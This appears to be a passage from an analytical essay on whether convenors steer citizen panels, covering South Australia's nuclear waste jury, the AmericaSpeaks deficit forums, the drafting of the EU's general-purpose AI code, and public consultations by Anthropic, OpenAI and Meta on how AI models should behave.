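The government had not formally adopted the recommendation but had reasons to like it, since the state was short of jobs and the facility promised a large income. The commission had said that the project would need broad social consent and support from both main parties. Critics therefore suspected that the government would use a consultation to manufacture that consent. One of the designers replied, in InDaily's *Nuclear jury about the big picture, not manufacturing consent* (2016), that the aim was to find out whether consent existed.

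The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organization that promotes citizen panels, designed the process, and the company DemocracyCo ran it. A first jury of about 50 people read the commission's report and chose the issues the whole state should discuss. Officials then visited 120 places and collected opinions from about 50,000 people. A second jury met for six days over three weekends. Newspapers reported 350 members, but Carson (2017), in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, counts 328, including some members of the first jury.

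On 6 November 2016, two-thirds of the second jury rejected the plan "under any circumstances", while a third would have pursued it under certain conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists the majority's reasons: they had too little information to say yes, Aboriginal people had not consented, and they had no confidence in the economic case. Jurors also doubted the government's ability to build and run such a facility.

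Carson and a five-member advisory board assessed the process afterwards, and both reported serious faults even though neither was fully independent. Carson was newDemocracy's research director, and the board was partly judging its own work because it was responsible for ensuring that the juries were fair.

### The question and the briefing

The government asked the second jury under what circumstances, "if any", the state could "pursue the opportunity" to store and dispose of foreign nuclear waste. "Opportunity" is a favourable word, but "if any" let jurors refuse outright, and most did. The advisory board credited the first jury with producing the question, so officials probably did not word it to secure approval. But the first jury had started from the report of a commission whose remit covered only nuclear activities. Nobody asked either jury whether the state would do better to spend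 the money on renewable energy.

The best evidence of attempted steering is the written material that the responsible agency distributed to the public. newDemocracy had advised the government to avoid one-sided presentations and not to "sell" an outcome, but according to Carson, the agency ignored this advice in much of the material. Jurors arrived feeling that the government was pushing something on them, and some showed the leaflets to facilitators as proof that it had already decided. Carson concedes that the material made the accusation plausible. newDemocracy had an interest in blaming the agency for the jurors' distrust, but it also had an interest in denying that the process was slanted, which Carson did not do.

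Speakers made matters worse on the second jury's first day by explaining how the commission had worked, because activists had attacked its integrity, and saying too little about what the state would build. Jurors then had to frame their questions with less information than the designers had planned. This could have hurt the plan's chances, since the majority later gave insufficient information as a reason for voting no.

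newDemocracy depends on the family foundation of its founder, Luca Belgiorno-Nettis, and jurors also passed around a claim that he had energy interests that would benefit from a yes. Carson replies that his family's company had invested in solar power, a competitor of nuclear energy, and had sold that investment in 2014. newDemocracy said nothing to the jurors at the time, because correcting them might have looked like steering. A facilitator in such a dispute has to either leave a false claim uncorrected or become a party to the dispute.

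### Who chose the witnesses

More than 100 witnesses appeared before the second jury. According to InDaily's *Nuclear jurors question witness selection process* (2016), each juror put five red stickers beside the names of the witnesses they wanted to hear. DemocracyCo then suggested adding others to balance the numbers for and against storage. One juror said the facilitators were unhappy with the jury's choices. Another was comfortable with the additions but saw "a slight bias" towards storage in the process.

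The organizers could argue that the additions filled gaps in the evidence. Jurors had said they wanted to understand the economic modelling, for example, but had not picked anyone to explain it, and InDaily reports further gaps on regulation and on radiation and health. A facilitator who fills such gaps makes the evidence more complete, but can also choose someone sympathetic. To judge which happened, an outsider would need to see the original list and the additions, and to know who proposed each one.

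Supporters of the plan made the opposite complaint. *Flawed jury process stacked the witness list* (Heard, 2016) objected that all the economics witnesses opposed the commission's proposal. The case for the facility rested largely on its economic benefits, so choosing these witnesses would have been a poor way to secure approval, if that was the organizers' aim. Green's side also had a formal way to influence the list, because the Conservation Council, an environmental organization, had a representative on the stakeholder group that advised DemocracyCo on witnesses. But the group's role was only advisory, and the council's chief executive also criticized the jury process.

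According to InDaily's *REVEALED* (2016), the advisory board's report mentioned public criticism of how the jury got its economics witnesses and listed witness selection among the problems. The board still found the statewide consultation as a whole respectful, unbiased and comprehensive. That general finding does not answer Heard's complaint, because a consultation can treat 50,000 people fairly overall and still give the 328 jurors a lopsided view of one subject.

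### Opponents on the jury

The organizers recruited the jurors at random to match a demographic profile, without asking their views on nuclear waste. But invitees could decline, and meeting on both days of a weekend lowered the response rate. In *Facts alone do not convince South Australians*, the industry publication World Nuclear News complained that people who had opted in were over-represented.

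Some of them were committed opponents. In the later sessions, a group of jurors wore red dots on their name tags to mean "no", which Carson compares to wearing a "GUILTY" pin on a criminal jury. newDemocracy noted about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. The advisory board also recorded concern that some jurors had pressured others during the writing of a minority report, which jurors presented at the end. A late finish on the fifth day had already cut into drafting time, which may have made pressure harder to resist. The political scientist Haydon Manning, who spent a day with the jury as an expert witness, called the process chaotic and biased in *Inside the chaos and bias of the citizens jury* (InDaily, 2016).

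Strong opponents were too few to decide the vote alone. Carson estimates that about 5 percent of jurors held strong views, roughly the share expected in the population. That is 16 of 328 jurors, while about 219 voted against the plan. Even if all 16 were opponents and none had served, 65 percent of the rest would still have voted no. They could have changed the result only by persuading or intimidating others, and Carson does not report a private survey that would show how many jurors they influenced.

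Opinion outside the jury is another check. The figures below come from the government's Community Views Report, as quoted by Friends of the Earth Australia (2016), which opposed the plan.

| Who answered | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached by telephone survey | Store other countries' waste in the state | 31% | 53% |
| About 4,000 randomly selected people | Keep exploring the proposal | 43% | 37% |
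| About 4,500 volunteers | Keep exploring the proposal | 29% | 64% |

Excluding the undecided, 63 percent of the telephone respondents opposed storage. A jury that resembled the public and learned nothing new could therefore have come close to a two-thirds vote against it without activists' influence. But the volunteers in the last row were far more hostile to storage than the random sample that answered the same question. If opponents were more willing to give up three weekends, self-selection would also have pushed the jury toward rejection.

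### What the premier did with the verdict

A convenor can also steer after a panel has finished, by choosing what to present alongside its report. Premier Jay Weatherill accepted that the jury had clearly opposed the plan "in its current form". Parliament of South Australia's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016) records him telling members that 43 percent of people in a representative survey supported "pursuing a nuclear waste disposal facility" and 37 percent opposed it. Later in the same statement, he more accurately described the 43 percent as wanting to continue exploring the issue. He did not mention the 53 percent who opposed storing the waste.

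He then announced that the government would not change policy or legislation for the time being, but would remain open to the idea. He said that only a referendum could establish social support, and that a local Aboriginal community should have a final veto over any facility on its land. Such a veto would address one of the jury's main objections. A referendum would also have let the government put the question again, this time to voters who had not spent six days considering it as the jurors had.

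The jury may not have decided the plan's fate. The opposition Liberal Party withdrew its support in the week after the verdict, and the commission had called agreement between the parties essential. Some politicians remained enthusiastic. A year later, in the Parliament of South Australia's *Joint Committee on Findings of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2017), the chair of a parliamentary committee on the plan still described it as a unique opportunity for growth. As with Ireland's Convention, the government could decide the response without controlling the members.

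### "Our Budget, Our Economy"

In the American case, critics suspected a funder of trying to steer the discussions. On 26 June 2010 AmericaSpeaks, a non-partisan organization that runs public forums, held discussions across the United States on how to reduce the federal deficit. It was due to present the results four days later to a commission that President Obama had asked for a deficit plan. Karpowitz and Raphael (2014), in *Introduction to Deliberation, democracy, and civic forums*, put attendance at over 3,000 in 19 communities, while Participedia's *Our Budget, Our Economy (United States)* (2012) gives the figure as 3,500 people in 58 cities.

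People applied to join the forums rather than being chosen by lottery, and the organizers also sought out some participants to balance the group. Karpowitz and Raphael report that the participants were fairly representative by income, age, ethnicity and party, which rules out obvious packing on those traits. But people who apply to spend a Saturday on the federal budget may well worry more about the deficit than their neighbours do, and these measures do not show whether the participants did.

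One sponsor was the foundation of Peter G. Peterson, a billionaire who campaigned for lower deficits. The think tank CEPR (2010), whose co-director Dean Baker was a leading critic of the forums, wrote that Peterson was "largely bankrolling" AmericaSpeaks to hold them. Levine (2010), a member of the AmericaSpeaks board, called this false and said several foundations with a liberal reputation had given more to the project. The Peterson Foundation (2010) records a grant of $310,000. The Kellogg and MacArthur foundations also contributed, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Americans Come Together to Send Strong Message to Congress about Fiscal Future*. Without the project's full accounts, nobody can work out Peterson's share. Even if the share were known, it would not show how much influence the money bought, as with drug companies' funding of patient organizations.

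Any influence is more likely to be found in the content. AmericaSpeaks drafted the briefing with a committee of 30 budget experts of differing ideologies. Each small group had to choose from more than 40 tax increases and spending cuts and agree on a package that would halve the deficit within 15 years. Participants then built their own packages. The experts may have balanced the options, but the task assumed that cutting the deficit was urgent, during a deep recession when many economists wanted the government to spend more. In SourceWatch's *America Speaks*, a page hostile to the event, one attendee describes slick, frightening videos about the deficit and charts without precise numbers.

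Baker predicted that the agenda and materials would lead most participants to choose big cuts to Social Security (the public pension scheme) and Medicare (public health insurance for older people). The political scientists Benjamin Page and Lawrence Jacobs also warned in advance that the Peterson foundation might sway the agenda and that participants might not be representative.

Participants overwhelmingly chose to strengthen Social Security by taxing high earners more, and did not grow keener on cutting pensions. At the time, the tax that funds Social Security applied only to the first $106,800 of a person's income. A majority wanted more government spending in the short term even if it raised the deficit. More than half of the groups missed the target of halving the deficit. Some participants successfully demanded that a single public health insurer for everyone be added to the options.

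Baker's prediction fits the health care results better. Liberals became more willing to accept a 5 percent cut in the projected growth of health spending, and newDemocracy Foundation's *America Speaks Our Budget Our Economy* (2013) reports 62 percent support for a 5 percent cut. That cut is much smaller than critics had feared, but in the direction they expected. Conservatives and moderates became much more supportive of defence cuts. Both shifts would please a sponsor who cared mainly about the deficit, and the materials, the discussion or both could have caused either shift.

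Karpowitz and Raphael conclude that there is no good evidence of manipulation. They want to strengthen such forums, and many of their figures come from *The Difference that Deliberation Makes* (Esterling, Fung and colleagues, 2010). The MacArthur Foundation funded that evaluation and had also helped fund the event. Karpowitz and Raphael report that 73 percent of participants agreed at least somewhat that the meeting was fair and unbiased, so about a quarter did not.

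Participants' confidence is also a poor measure of how well the briefing informed them. According to newDemocracy's summary, 85 percent felt better informed about the budget. CEPR's *Poll Finds AmericaSpeaks Participants Poorly Informed About the Deficit and Economy* (2010) describes an exit poll of 74 people, most of whom did not know how large the deficit had been just before the recession. CEPR had attacked the event before it began, and the poll covered only a small share of participants. But the question mattered, because someone who thinks the deficit was always huge will draw different conclusions from someone who knows that the recession greatly increased it.

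### What a better test would need

These cases show that participants can reject a convenor's apparent preference or a sponsor's framing, but not how often steering works. Suppose 100 convenors who want a "yes" each run a slanted panel, and 65 of them get it. If 100 neutral convenors put the same questions to similar panels and 50 of those say yes, the slant produced 15 extra approvals, even though 35 of the slanted panels said no. Someone who studied only those 35 would conclude that citizens are hard to steer. Similarly, the South Australian jury might have rejected the plan by an even larger majority if the official leaflets had been balanced.

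Panels that agree with their convenors are just as hard to interpret on their own. The convenor may have had the better argument, or the members may have agreed with the convenor from the start. A proper test would therefore include such panels and compare them with panels on the same question convened by someone with no stake in the answer. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to panels that differ only in the briefing, the witnesses or the wording of the question.

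Even for a single panel, organizers could collect far better evidence than they did for the nuclear jury. They could survey members privately from the start and record who asks for each change to a draft. They could also ask the convenor to record its preferred outcome before recruitment begins, and ask both those who accept the invitation and those who decline it for their opinion.

Carson now thinks newDemocracy should have run seven local juries of 40 to 50 people before bringing them together, because smaller groups talk more and can hear different witnesses. Separate juries would also have given researchers seven verdicts to compare, and a faction in one jury could not have put pressure on the other six.

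## AI: a code drafted with stakeholders, and panels of the public on how models should behave

A company that asks the public how its AI models should behave has a stake in the answer and controls the process, much as the South Australian government did over nuclear waste. A government that regulates AI companies has a different problem, because it needs technical knowledge from companies with a stake in the rules. The European Union faced this problem when it drew up a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT.

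The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models from August 2025, and the code offers one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance another way. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of these models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few companies with the most advanced ones. The code serves as an interim guide until Europe adopts formal technical standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

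### Who drafted the code, and who had access to them

The Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen experts to draft the code from September 2024. Euronews (2025) reports that some 1,000 participants could give them feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that the participants came from industry, civil society and universities, and that experts chaired the four working groups. Unlike the delegates in American negotiated rulemaking, the participants did not have to agree on a text and none could veto one, so their influence depended on persuading the chairs.

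The Commission gave companies that develop general-purpose models better access to the chairs than other participants by inviting them to separate workshops. This was practical because the companies would have to carry out the measures and knew most about how they tested their models. But it also meant they could make claims about cost or feasibility with no critic present to challenge them.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process through interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews, they concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the two groups said had privileged access. In an opinion article in June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote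 that the Commission was again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

Other participants were included but could not always contribute effectively. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some praised the process as inclusive but said that the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required were barriers. Such demands favour organizations with large staffs, as they do in American negotiated rulemaking. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council, which took part on behalf of authors, called the procedures flawed and favourable to the industry.

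Campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission hired to help with the code had conflicts of interest, according to Kroet (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. This is an allegation, but such conflicts would matter because whoever summarizes a thousand participants' comments can affect which ones the chairs notice.

### A risk that moved to the optional list

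The most advanced models come under special rules because they may pose "systemic" risks, and the drafters had to decide which of these developers must always assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that were optional to assess, along with harm to privacy. CDT, a digital rights organization, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the preamble to the AI Act gives both as examples of systemic risk.

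The dispute was about whether a systemic risk has to result from a model's advanced capabilities. Suppose employers use a leading model to sort job applications, and it unfairly marks down older people. A much weaker model could do the same, so the harm does not come, on a narrow reading of the Act, from the capabilities that put the leading model under the special rules. One reply is that a widely used model can repeat the bias at thousands of employers, which makes the harm systemic whatever its cause. CDT thought the drafters had adopted the narrow reading.

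Members of the European Parliament protested too. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their complaint that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law Parliament had agreed. The final code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and should consider examples that include discrimination and privacy. The critics therefore won some concessions, but the final code gives developers more room than the early drafts did to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of their models.

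Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the third draft was narrower. This timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but the chairs could also have reached the narrow reading on legal grounds, without pressure from Meta.

### The companies that signed

Companies complained that the code would be a burden, and the American government supported them. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, and Washington accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission offered signatories a lighter administrative burden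 but refused to delay enforcement of the law. The Commission could cite the independence of the experts who drafted the code to rebut suspicions that companies had captured the process and written it themselves, but this does not address the complaint that companies had more access to those experts.

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories on 1 August. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had declined to sign and was still not on the list.

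Meta's refusal to sign shows that the code did not give every large developer what it wanted. But it is weak evidence against capture, because a code can be looser than legislators intended and still stricter than one company will accept. The number of signatures is also weak evidence of whether companies like the code, because the AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. By contrast, the American code for mobile apps failed partly because a company lost nothing by ignoring it.

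The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The code's vague terms leave many questions open, such as how much testing is enough. Authors' groups and rights campaigners could comment on the drafts, but a taskforce of signatories gives the companies another forum to discuss what the code requires of them.

### Three companies ask the public

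The participants in the code spoke for organizations or had professional expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted people who had neither role.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Survey company's sample of US adults | People in 19 countries who could read English | Members of YouGov's opt-in panels in four countries |
| Participants | 1,002 | About 1,000 | 1,545, and 1,108 controls |
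| What they did | Voted on statements and could add their own | Ranked chatbot answers and rated criteria | Discussed proposals for a weekend, then rated them |
| Who wrote the options | Mostly participants, after 21 examples from the researchers | Mostly language models | The organizers |

None of the three chose participants by lottery from the whole population. Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants never discussed the questions with one another, so these exercises were surveys rather than mini-publics. Meta's forum was a mini-public, but its members came from a survey panel that people had chosen to join.

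### How Anthropic turned votes into training

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a constitution, or list of principles. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices shape what it learns to say. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the public supplied the principles. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit.

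The participants matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because people in a pilot without this filter had given confused answers. Screening made the statements more usable but excluded people who have never followed news about AI but may still be affected by it.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After casting 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and ideas that training could not carry out, such as having the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements, so a typical participant judged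 about one in seven.

The software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. For each statement $s$, the researchers multiplied the estimated shares of the groups that agreed:

$$\text{consensus}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s).$$

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. In effect, a statement needed a score of about 0.72. A statement with 95 percent support in group A and 70 percent in group B would score 0.665 and fail, even though it would have the support of about 86 percent of all participants, since group A is larger. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 85 percent in the other would score 0.765 and pass.

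This partly answers an objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule, because the larger group cannot push through a principle that the smaller one widely rejects. But a minority too small or scattered to form its own group has no such protection. If 5 percent of each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement still scores about 0.90.

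Researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
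| Accuracy on school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings come from people who talked to two models at once and chose the answer they preferred. On this scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the difference in harmlessness only just significant, but their table labels the measure "harmfulness", which leaves some doubt about whether a higher score is better.

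The public's model showed less social bias than the other on all nine traits tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The public's constitution includes a principle favoring answers that suit people with disabilities, which may have caused the improvement. Its emphasis on impartiality is another possible cause, because the questions in the bias test don't give enough information to answer them, and a model scores well if it declines to guess. The public's model was also more inclined to decline political questions. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so the results can't separate these explanations or show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

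The models also differed on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. Huang and colleagues accept that such examples do not measure how closely a model follows its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

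The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the project for it, but the rest of the public's constitution did not replace Anthropic's own. The principles also left open what a model should do when two of them conflict. A participant could agree with both being helpful and avoiding harm without having to say which mattered more.

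### OpenAI compares the public with its Model Spec

OpenAI asked people to judge particular answers rather than write general rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the public's preferences with the company's Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave. The company had already run pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

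Each participant saw five to 20 requests for which people might disagree about the best answer. For each request, the participant ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking and rated some criteria for a good answer. In one request, an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. OpenAI had chosen the requests and used language models to write the answers from several points of view.

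Participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to it. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences likely influenced how its model interpreted the Spec. The model could therefore have favoured a popular answer even where the text gave no clear guidance. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often two participants agreed, since no single ranking can match people who disagree.

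OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

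It also said that changes to parts higher in the Spec's order of authority were less likely to succeed. The public could thus influence the defaults more easily than the company's basic rules. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such methods.

*CoVal*, a follow-up by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), focuses on the criteria. Each participant rated six criteria for an answer and could write others, but nobody else saw or rated those additions. The researchers published about 15,000 criteria, many of them conflicting, and a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request.

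Shortening the lists can remove useful minority views. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one item calling for relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user asks, but the short list includes neither. In a discussion, someone who knew Senegal could have explained why the religious context mattered economically, and others might have changed their ratings.

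The researchers also tested whether scores based on the criteria could predict which new answers people would prefer. Individuals chose the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60 percent of judgments, while the scores matched the group's average ordering about 75 percent of the time. One would expect this difference when people disagree.

### Meta's forums and opinion change

Of the three companies, only Meta had people discuss the questions and compared them with a control group. Its October 2023 forum was a Deliberative Poll, like the one in Dallas, but online. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab directed the design, working with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. People in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in separate video discussions (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). Software, rather than a moderator,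 managed the queue to speak and prompted quiet members. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing.

Chang and colleagues go too far when they call the participants "highly representative" and say the results apply to each country's population. YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people. Roughly a third were interested, and fewer than one in ten took part. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. The researchers weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, but not by interest in AI.

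The controls had also expressed interest in the forum but received no invitation, which makes them a better comparison group than people who had refused. They answered the same questions before and after the weekend. The clearest changes concerned whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations. The table shows the participants' change on a scale from 0 to 10, minus the controls' change.

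| Should a chatbot use past conversations? | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Yes, if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Opinion in all four countries moved in the same direction on both proposals, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Participants wanted chatbots to remember them, but only if the chatbots did so openly and let them delete the record.

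Of the 36 proposals in the comparison, ratings changed significantly on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. That is 30 of 144 tests, when chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed some opinions, but most ratings moved little relative to the controls. Opinion sometimes moved in opposite directions in different countries. Support for letting users secretly rely on a chatbot in their relationships with other people fell by 0.73 in Brazil and rose by 0.45 in Germany.

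The German changes are less certain. German participants and controls had differed significantly on 13 proposals before the forum began, and five of the eight significant changes were on those proposals. In all five, participants moved towards the controls' starting point. For example, participants began at 3.77 and controls at 4.83 on allowing informed users to have romantic relationships with chatbots, and participants then rose by 0.60 relative to the controls. Some of that rise may be regression to the mean.

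The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between four and nine percentage points. A company that sells AI products would welcome this, and a sceptic might suspect that the briefing steered participants. Chang and colleagues report these increases without subtracting the change in the control group, so the figures are weaker evidence of the forum's effect. Meta also chose the countries, and none of the 36 proposals dealt with whether it should put chatbots into its services at all. But support fell for using conversations without telling people, which is some evidence against steering because that option would have given Meta more freedom.

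Broxmeyer (2024) reports in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta's teams were still reviewing the findings six months later. Meta later said in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum had guided features such as user notifications, informed its approach to chatbot memory, and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. The preferences Meta cites on memory match the forum's results. But this is Meta's own account of its decisions, and it could have cited the same figures even if it had already planned to add memory.

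### Later forums

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024 on how personal and proactive AI agents should be. An agent carries out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 controls. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that participants broadly supported personalized AI within limits.

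In November 2025, six companies shared a forum on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes 503 participants in India and the United States, and lists Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to fit the agenda to its own product, but all six may want people to accept agents.

The Collective Intelligence Project ran a survey on agents alongside it, as part of its Global Dialogues series (*Frontier AI Agents with collective input*). In results from the series published in *Democracy and AI*, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, but only 28 percent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Some participants evidently trusted an AI's judgment without wanting it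 to have the power to override rules, and a discussion could have explored that distinction.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also used the method for legislation. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 Deliberative Poll on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions about people. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups. Companies that use such algorithms have a stake in these proposals, so a parallel panel of delegates from those companies and from consumer groups would have made a useful comparison.

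### Where insiders and the public differ

None of these projects had a panel of stakeholders and a panel of citizens deliberate on the same question. The closest comparisons were between a company's own document and the public's answers.

Anthropic's constitution and the public's shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour. Anthropic's drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The overlap is only a rough measure of agreement between insiders and the public. Seven of the 21 example statements came from Anthropic's constitution, and the researchers decided which public statements were usable. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference because participants contributed so many statements of their own.

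At OpenAI, some of the gap may have come from the task. Each participant judged one answer to one person, and might reasonably see no harm in a persuasive political message. OpenAI's reviewers also considered the risk of someone using the model to send tailored messages to millions of voters. The company concluded that larger changes would need more deliberation and expert advice. This caution about the survey results was reasonable, but it also let the company keep its existing policy without finding out whether participants would have agreed after considering the wider risk.

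In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 AI experts and 5,400 American adults some of the same questions. In April 2025 it reported that 56 percent of the experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Yet majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The survey cannot show what delegates of AI companies would accept, because the experts spoke for themselves and the questions were mostly about AI's effects rather than how a model should answer.

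The comparison of British jurors with physicians on AI explanations was also indirect. The dispute over Europe's code would allow a fairer comparison. Developers, rights groups and a randomly selected citizen panel could all consider whether companies should have to test every advanced model for discrimination, with the same briefing on the cost of the tests and the harm they might prevent.
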